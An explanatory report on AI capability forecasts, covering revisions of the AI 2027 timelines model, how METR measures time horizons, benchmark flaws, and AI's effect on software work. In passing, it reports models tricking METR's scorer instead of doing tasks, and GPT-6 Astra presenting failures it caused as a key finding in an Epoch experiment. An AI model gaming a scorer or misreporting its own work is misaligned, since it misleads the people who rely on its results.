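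The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that many curves fit the data and that the original case for a faster-than-exponential curve was underdeveloped. But it defends that curve, and Lifland now thinks it should have had more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. Long tasks also share more skills than short ones do, so learning to do one kind of long task should help more with other kinds.

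This is a good argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but it gives no reason to think that the bend had begun at 15 minutes, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 3%. The May revision had already partly fixed this by making the faster curve more likely as horizons grow and by adding uncertainty about its rate. Lifland also had a fair answer to the nanosecond test, which was that anyone who starts the model with a much weaker AI should lower the chance that the faster curve has begun.

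Titotal was right about a bug. The model assumes that AI speeds up research more and more on the way to the milestone. In one example, where the speed-up rises from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, the program used 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. Fixing this delayed the median forecast by nine months. Together with the changes made in May, the fix moved the time-horizon method's date from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

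Titotal also thought that people should not base life decisions on such a weakly supported model. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone who starts law school without considering AI is implicitly betting that it won't soon transform the profession. This is true, but a model whose forecast shifts by more than two years after outsiders examine it is more useful for showing that an early date is possible than for choosing between 2027 and 2030. Lifland seems to have recognized this in April 2025, when his median of 2030 allowed for unknown mistakes.

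### Later, then sooner

The December 2025 model pushed the dates back again. With all settings in both models at their medians, it put the superhuman coder about five years later than the original time-horizon method did, according to the AI Futures Project. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, partly because of the bug and diminishing returns. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. Revised estimates of other settings added the remaining year.

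Most of this reflected better modelling rather than disappointing progress in AI. The forecasters attributed only about 0.6 years of it to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than they had expected. Kokotajlo largely deferred to the model, although his intuition was that the automated coder was no more than five years away. The model's date still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. On Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the faster-than-exponential trend with a plain exponential would have delayed it by five years, to 2034.

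In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, after METR had updated its test suite and results for newer models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. That change was a judgement, as no benchmark had measured the required horizon.

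The AI Futures Project also cited the commercial success of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The forecasters had also checked their scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would mean the automated coder arrives in 2028. They later raised the estimate to 75%.

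By August the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift rather than time horizons. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

In the simplest version, the extra speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working at twice their unaided speed, so the extra was 1, and that it was doubling every five months. The automated coder would come when uplift reached 20, making the extra 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. (Uplift of 20 may seem high for a milestone that requires AI only to match human coders. But by the time AI can do the hardest parts of the job alone, it should be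 far faster than people at the rest.)

The forecast's weak point is its figure for present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's own staff reported an average of 4, which may well be biased upward. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 1.04 would move the forecast date for the automated coder back to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would bring it forward to autumn 2027.

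Forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the settings for all three. Their final forecasts also remained very wide, with Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder running from June 2027 to October 2070.

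### The November 2026 revision

Less than three months later, the forecasters changed their views substantially. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company with one would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Such a system needs research taste, which the superhuman coder's definition leaves out, and under the project's definitions it must also be an automated coder.

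All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if companies and governments do not deliberately slow down. In August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast has moved further, since in August it put even the automated coder in 2030.

The main reason was an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR combined many tests into one score and estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80% of the recent acceleration came from AI itself.

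Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly 1 plus four-fifths of the extra 0.9. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. In the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

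METR's finding that progress has sped up is fairly solid. The new rate was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests are. It is far less certain how much of the speed-up is due to AI. According to 凤凰网, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. The 80% figure is also explicitly a guess, and it covers only one company. If the true share were 40%, AI would account for a speed-up of less than 1.4 times, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

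*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their forecasts after METR's report, alongside many sceptics. The AI Futures Project now estimates that the acceleration from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though in August it estimated that progress across a range of measures was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the scenario's date will have proved very accurate. Little of that accuracy would come from the original time-horizon model, because the corrected version gave a median of November 2029 for the superhuman coder, a less demanding milestone.

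## How coding ability is measured

All of these forecasts are based on test results, so flaws in the tests make the forecasts less reliable. Most coding benchmarks report the percentage of problems a model solves. METR's time horizon expresses results in hours of human work, which is easier to picture but much harder to calculate. Both approaches have had trouble keeping up with improving models, because a test is no longer useful for comparing the best models once they nearly always pass it.

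### Passing the tests

For a long time the best-known coding benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from a real open-source Python project. The model gets the project's code from just before someone fixed the problem, along with the written report of the problem, and has to write its own fix. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so these tests check whether the model has solved the problem. The second group passed both before and after it, so these tests check whether the model has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

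The benchmark is called "Verified" because programmers removed problems with vague descriptions or unfair tests from an earlier, larger set, but they evidently missed many. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

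The first fault is hard to avoid with public code because the fixes are on the internet too, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. The second arises because programmers usually write tests to confirm their own fix. If a test checks for the exact wording of that fix's error message, an equally good fix with a different message will fail.

Overly strict tests and memorized answers distort scores more together than either does alone. Suppose 10% of the problems have tests that reject everything except the original fix. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 90%, and the surest way to score higher would be to remember the original fixes. Gains near the top of the scale might therefore reflect better memory rather than better programming.

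### Satisfying the maintainer

Even faultless tests miss much of what makes code good. A change can pass every test and still duplicate something the project already has, or rewrite files unnecessarily. Maintainers, the people who look after a project, reject such changes because they will have to work with the code later. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

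FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them, meaning accept them into the project (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That leaves plenty of room for the benchmark to measure improvement on a standard that human contributors routinely have to meet.

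A maintainer's standard is closer to the real job but less precise, because two good maintainers can disagree about the same change. Neither benchmark shows how large a task a model can handle, since a score of 49.1% could mean success on about half of tasks that take an afternoon or a month.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures the size of each task by how long it takes a human to complete. Version 1.1 of its test suite, which it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and security. They range from looking up a fact to completing a project that takes more than a day. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic scorer.

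METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

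METR staff then choose a scaffold, try it on a small separate set of tasks, and launch six independent runs of the model on each task in the main set. They also look for runs in which the model tricked the scorer instead of doing the work, and change those scores where necessary. All this takes at least one or two weeks.

METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for every task. It fits a logistic curve through them, which is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

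*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)))

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *b* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two makes as much difference as going from ten hours to twenty.

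This example uses a horizon of 27 hours, METR's latest figure for the best public models, and a slope of 0.6, chosen for illustration. A 54-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e<sup>0.6</sup>), or about 35%. At the 80% horizon, *p* is 0.8, so *b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 shows that the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 27 hours, or about 5.4 hours. The table gives more points on the same curve.

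| Task length in human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 13.5 hours | 65% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |
| 108 hours | 23% |

On these numbers, a model with a horizon of more than three working days would still fail about 5% of one-hour tasks. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

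### What the hours mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a person would take to do the task. An AI agent usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for 27 hours.

METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take testers who have never seen the code before, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on a program for years might finish the same task much sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day, even in software. METR expects horizons in other fields to be very different.

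A model's failures are partly random and partly concentrated on particular tasks. METR, which then estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Running a model again after it fails is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate suggests.

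### The November 2026 results

METR's latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is 3.3 doublings a year, or roughly a tenfold increase. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. (The two end points alone would give a doubling time of about 4.2 months, but they come from different sets of tasks.)

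METR needed the new tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite, as its website had warned since May. The problem was already visible in February with Claude Opus 4.6, as METR's Ajeya Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. With so few unsolved tasks left, METR could not easily tell how much further the model's ability went.

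In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. After seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the prediction to over 100 hours on the sort of tasks METR was then using. The November figure is much closer to the first prediction, but it doesn't show that the second was wrong, because METR had changed the tasks in between.

On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled professionals who tried them. (In an optimisation task, the aim is to improve a score, such as the speed of a program, as far as possible.) Many paid programmers would struggle to do as well as these professionals, but the superhuman coder is held to a higher standard, that of the best engineers at a leading AI company.

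METR also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that the staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. These two statements are hard to reconcile, and METR's own rating is probably more reliable. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

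This is probably partly because reinforcement learning favours work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found signs in three measures that AI progress had sped up, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that there may not have been the same speed-up in work that is harder to check. METR's results aren't enough to determine whether there was, because METR has only a few judgement tasks and no natural scale for them. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

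### Errors in the human times

The method depends on human completion times, but METR did not measure all of them. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The share is much higher for long tasks, which are slow and expensive to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the November suite are mostly estimates.

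METR thinks its measured times are probably too long, because its testers lack the background knowledge an employee would have. But METR also leaves out failed attempts, which biases the times downward. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after eight, the recorded time is three hours, although the task is clearly harder than that.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much such errors matter. Counting the failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

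If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. If so, a typical professional would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

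### Too few long tasks

The choice of tasks affects the estimated growth rate more than errors in timing do. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because estimates for older models went down and estimates for newer ones went up. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

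A time horizon therefore depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it, and METR says it updated its collection without rigid rules for selecting tasks. Adding more long tasks does at least make the results less noisy. After the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

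A small suite is also easier for models to learn in advance, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. In a research note from March, METR (2026) reported that most models had similar 50% horizons with or without the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% without them. The drop came from the model's high scores on the public RE-Bench tasks, which METR thought it had earned legitimately. This looks more like another sign of how much a few long tasks can change the result than like cheating.

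### The shape of the curve

The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with models that estimate the relationship from the data. They fitted the models to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicted the results on the rest. Their models did better than the logistic formula on all twelve measures of accuracy.

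They found that the assumption holds fairly well over most of the range but fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth between them probably took little improvement in ability.

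This is a serious criticism of how people read the early part of the chart, but it matters little for the recent part, because the new and old curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also do not challenge the exponential trend. They calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and the rescaled scores almost exactly reproduced METR's chart. METR's numbers seem to track how good models are at this set of tasks, even where the label in minutes is misleading.

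More importantly, they warn that their data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and there is no reason to expect the relationship to stay the same beyond that. If tasks of 50 to 200 hours turn out to be about equally hard for AI, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in the models. Horizons could also stall while models keep improving, if difficulty rises faster with length.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one, and critics disagree about whether it is too high or too low. The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. METR (2026) explained in a January note that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the whole curve. The March note found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise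 their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss thinks METR's figures apply only to a task of typical difficulty, while harder tasks lower the true horizon. But METR fits its curve to all the tasks, including the hard ones, so the curve should already reflect much of this variation. Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model explicitly accounts for differences in difficulty, and for the strongest AI systems it gives nearly the same curve as METR's method. A tenfold error therefore seems unlikely. Even if Moss is right, forecasts would shift by only about a year, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings and those take about a year at the current rate. Moss gives a similar figure.

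### Whether very long tasks exist

Cotra raises a different problem, which better data would not solve. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up because each step depends on what the programmer has just learned. But a month-long project is usually easy to split among several people, who may well finish it sooner than one person could. Projects that take years of work nearly always consist of many smaller ones.

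METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. But if most large software projects are collections of jobs lasting a week or two, few tasks are long in METR's sense. A model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because the people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project into parts that don't require that understanding might take two months. It could still work for a surprisingly large class of software. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a task would take a team instead of one person.

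This affects the forecasts that require an automated coder to have a horizon of a year or more. If Cotra is even partly right, the jump from a week to a year could be much smaller than it looks on the chart, where it takes five or six doublings. The forecasters' own doubts about which horizon to require seem well justified.

### Real work

In the same week as METR's report, OpenAI announced that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to quantify the difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Faisal reports that Naam found horizons, at an 80% success rate, of about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes for work inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

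The comparison is rough. Naam's longer figures are converted from Epoch AI's index of general capability rather than measured by METR. And if the companies timed the work by how long their own staff would take, the same job would look shorter than it does on METR's scale, which is based on how long a newcomer would take. Still, only a very large correction would bring 16 minutes near nine hours. Much of the gap probably comes from the messiness of real tasks.

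In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

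The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Automatic tests might not have caught this, because the program ran and the numbers were real, but an experienced researcher would have been suspicious of the numbers.

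In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, not even the two in the title, which led Epoch's capability index.

These results are compatible with the rapid gains on benchmarks. Much of Epoch's work isn't coding, and the models were weakest where judgement mattered most, as they were in METR's tests. The standard is also all or nothing. Hong and colleagues point out that a human employee who handed in work at the 65% level would have to revise it or see it rejected. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% it does so about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. A model could therefore improve steadily for years while almost never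 completing the task, then become almost reliable within a few releases.

Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, and the way Epoch selects them makes complete successes harder to see. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks the models can already do, the models will always look unready on the remaining ones, and the number of tasks removed will be a better measure of progress.

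## Effects on software work and the economy

Software companies have handed far more of their work to AI than Epoch has, but their figures for how much AI helps often measure different things.

### Share, volume, time and value

A company can measure the share of its code that AI writes, the total volume of code, the time AI saves on each task, or the value of what the company produces. Any one of these can rise a lot while another barely changes.

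An AI model can write 90% of an engineer's code whether the total amount of code stays the same or grows tenfold. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 10 while the model writes 90, or still write 100 while the model adds 900. Neither the model's share nor the total measures how much time the engineer saved, since checking unfamiliar code can take longer than writing it, and time saved on code that nobody needed has little value.

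In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent in spring 2026 reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a developer might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, which is ten times as fast, but if the dashboard was worth only two hours of work, the developer has gained just one hour. METR warns that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

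### Trials with developers

Developers can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

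The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. The trial was also small. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that a repeat could plausibly have found anything from a 55% decrease in task time to a 193% increase, assuming that results vary as much as they do between trials in medicine and economics.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to reduce the time tasks took, by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

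These are the low uplift figures that METR distrusts because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In addition, 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

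Developers who hold back a few tasks from a trial can badly distort its result. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks and one 20-hour task. If AI saves 5% on each small task and cuts the large one to two hours, the total falls from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer leaves out the large task, the measured saving is only 5%.

Many developers also had several agents running at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. METR concluded that AI probably sped these developers up, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the effects for the missing tasks and developers. It gets a speed-up of only about 20%, even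 with assumptions chosen to favour large effects. But it bases its estimate for the missing developers partly on the largest effect among those who took part, and the effect for those who refused may well have been more extreme.

A more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and all had eight hours of active working time for the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

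That is a big difference between two models released only months apart, but it comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work that suits AI best. The pilot also didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. Multiplying its 1.8 by the earlier trial's result would not give that figure, because the people and tasks were different.

### Rewriting Bun and GitHub Copilot

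Large real projects are less controlled than trials but closer to the work companies pay for. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, in the language Zig. Zig programmers have to decide when to release each piece of memory, and mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. In the language Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes before anyone can run the code.

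In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to do the same work.

Sumner made the main decisions, which were to translate the code all at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. A trial run on three of the 1,448 files followed. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing each other's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed. Eventually 64 copies of Claude were working in parallel, while other copies reviewed each change, looking for reasons it was wrong. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and, when something went wrong, had Claude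 change the process instead of fixing the code by hand.

The project suited AI unusually well. The old program already showed what the new one should do. Bun's tests, which contain a million checks, also worked on the Rust version because they are written in a third language. This removed most of the difficulty that AI 2027 calls missing feedback.

The port also works well enough to use. Sumner says that Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and that it starts 10% faster on Linux but hardly anyone noticed a difference otherwise. An installed copy of Claude Code that Willison (2026) examined contained the version number of a Bun release that wasn't yet public, which supports the claim that Claude Code uses the port. Sumner has a conflict of interest, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

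GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes. The old and new code ran side by side so GitHub could keep releasing updates, and both people and automated tests checked the work. If all the new code arrived in those 128 sets, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is a lot to review carefully.

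*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. That is about 15 cents per line, excluding salaries. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), one engineer drove most of the work with a team's support, and thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

The gain from these projects is the difference in value between the new program and the old one with patches, because neither company would have paid a team to do the rewrite. Sumner says Bun could not realistically go a year without improvements for users, and had planned to manage its memory problems with stricter coding rules. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise writes that GitHub could not have afforded such a rewrite before agents. This gain is harder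 to measure than a team's pay for a year, and probably smaller.

An 11-day rewrite also leaves programmers few new features to copy, because the old program barely has time to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because other programmers keep adding features to the old version, which the new one must then match, so a nine-month plan can take more than two years.

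Fable 5 had a finished program to copy when it ported half a million lines of Bun, but most paid work doesn't offer one. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects from start to finish, including web applications, data analysis, architecture and video. In July 2026, Fable 5 succeeded at 16.1% of them, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*. The best system in October 2025 had managed 2.5%. Despite this progress, Fable 5 still failed at most of the projects. Much of the index isn't programming, so this is only indirect evidence about software work, but it is a good reason not to judge a whole profession by the tasks that suit AI best.

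### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the progress

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus for investors puts Claude's share of the company's code at about 90%. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an amended version says that the share was over 90% in September 2026, and that engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as they did on average in 2024.

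An earlier Anthropic figure was much lower, with each contributor adding 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to 2024. The two figures use different baselines and may cover different people, so they don't show that output rose more than fivefold in a single quarter.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can at most double the number of projects they finish, and with it the amount of code those projects need. Any further increase in code has to come from writing more per project, such as additional checks, better tools or just longer programs. Some of this is useful, but after dozens of versions of an analysis, another one is rarely worth as much as the first.

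Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate how much the 8-fold increase was worth. If *M* is the growth in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, their total output grows by a factor of

*U* = *M*<sup>*β*</sup>

With *β* at one half, 8 times the code makes a researcher 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else. This version of the model assumes that extra code can partly replace other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa varied how easily code can replace that work, and the productivity multiplier stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. It is this stable only by mathematical coincidence, because *M* is close to 7.4.

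The coincidence disappears at 45. The formula gives 6.7, but varying the same assumption over the same range gives results from 3.7 to 12. The much more impressive-sounding headline figure is therefore less informative about productivity.

These estimates also treat a line of AI code as equal to a line of human code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing 45 by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 gives about 25, which would lower the productivity gain from 6.7 to 5. Researchers also write more code that they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and a complete rerun of a statistical analysis for one sanity check. People may also write more code than is useful because writing it with AI can be fun.

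Kwa's best guess for the second quarter was a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Research also needs computing power, which faster coding doesn't supply, so overall progress would speed up by less. Outsiders can't easily check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

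### Jobs for beginners

Anthropic's engineers are a small and unusual group. For programmers in general, payroll records are better evidence than lines of code. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown.

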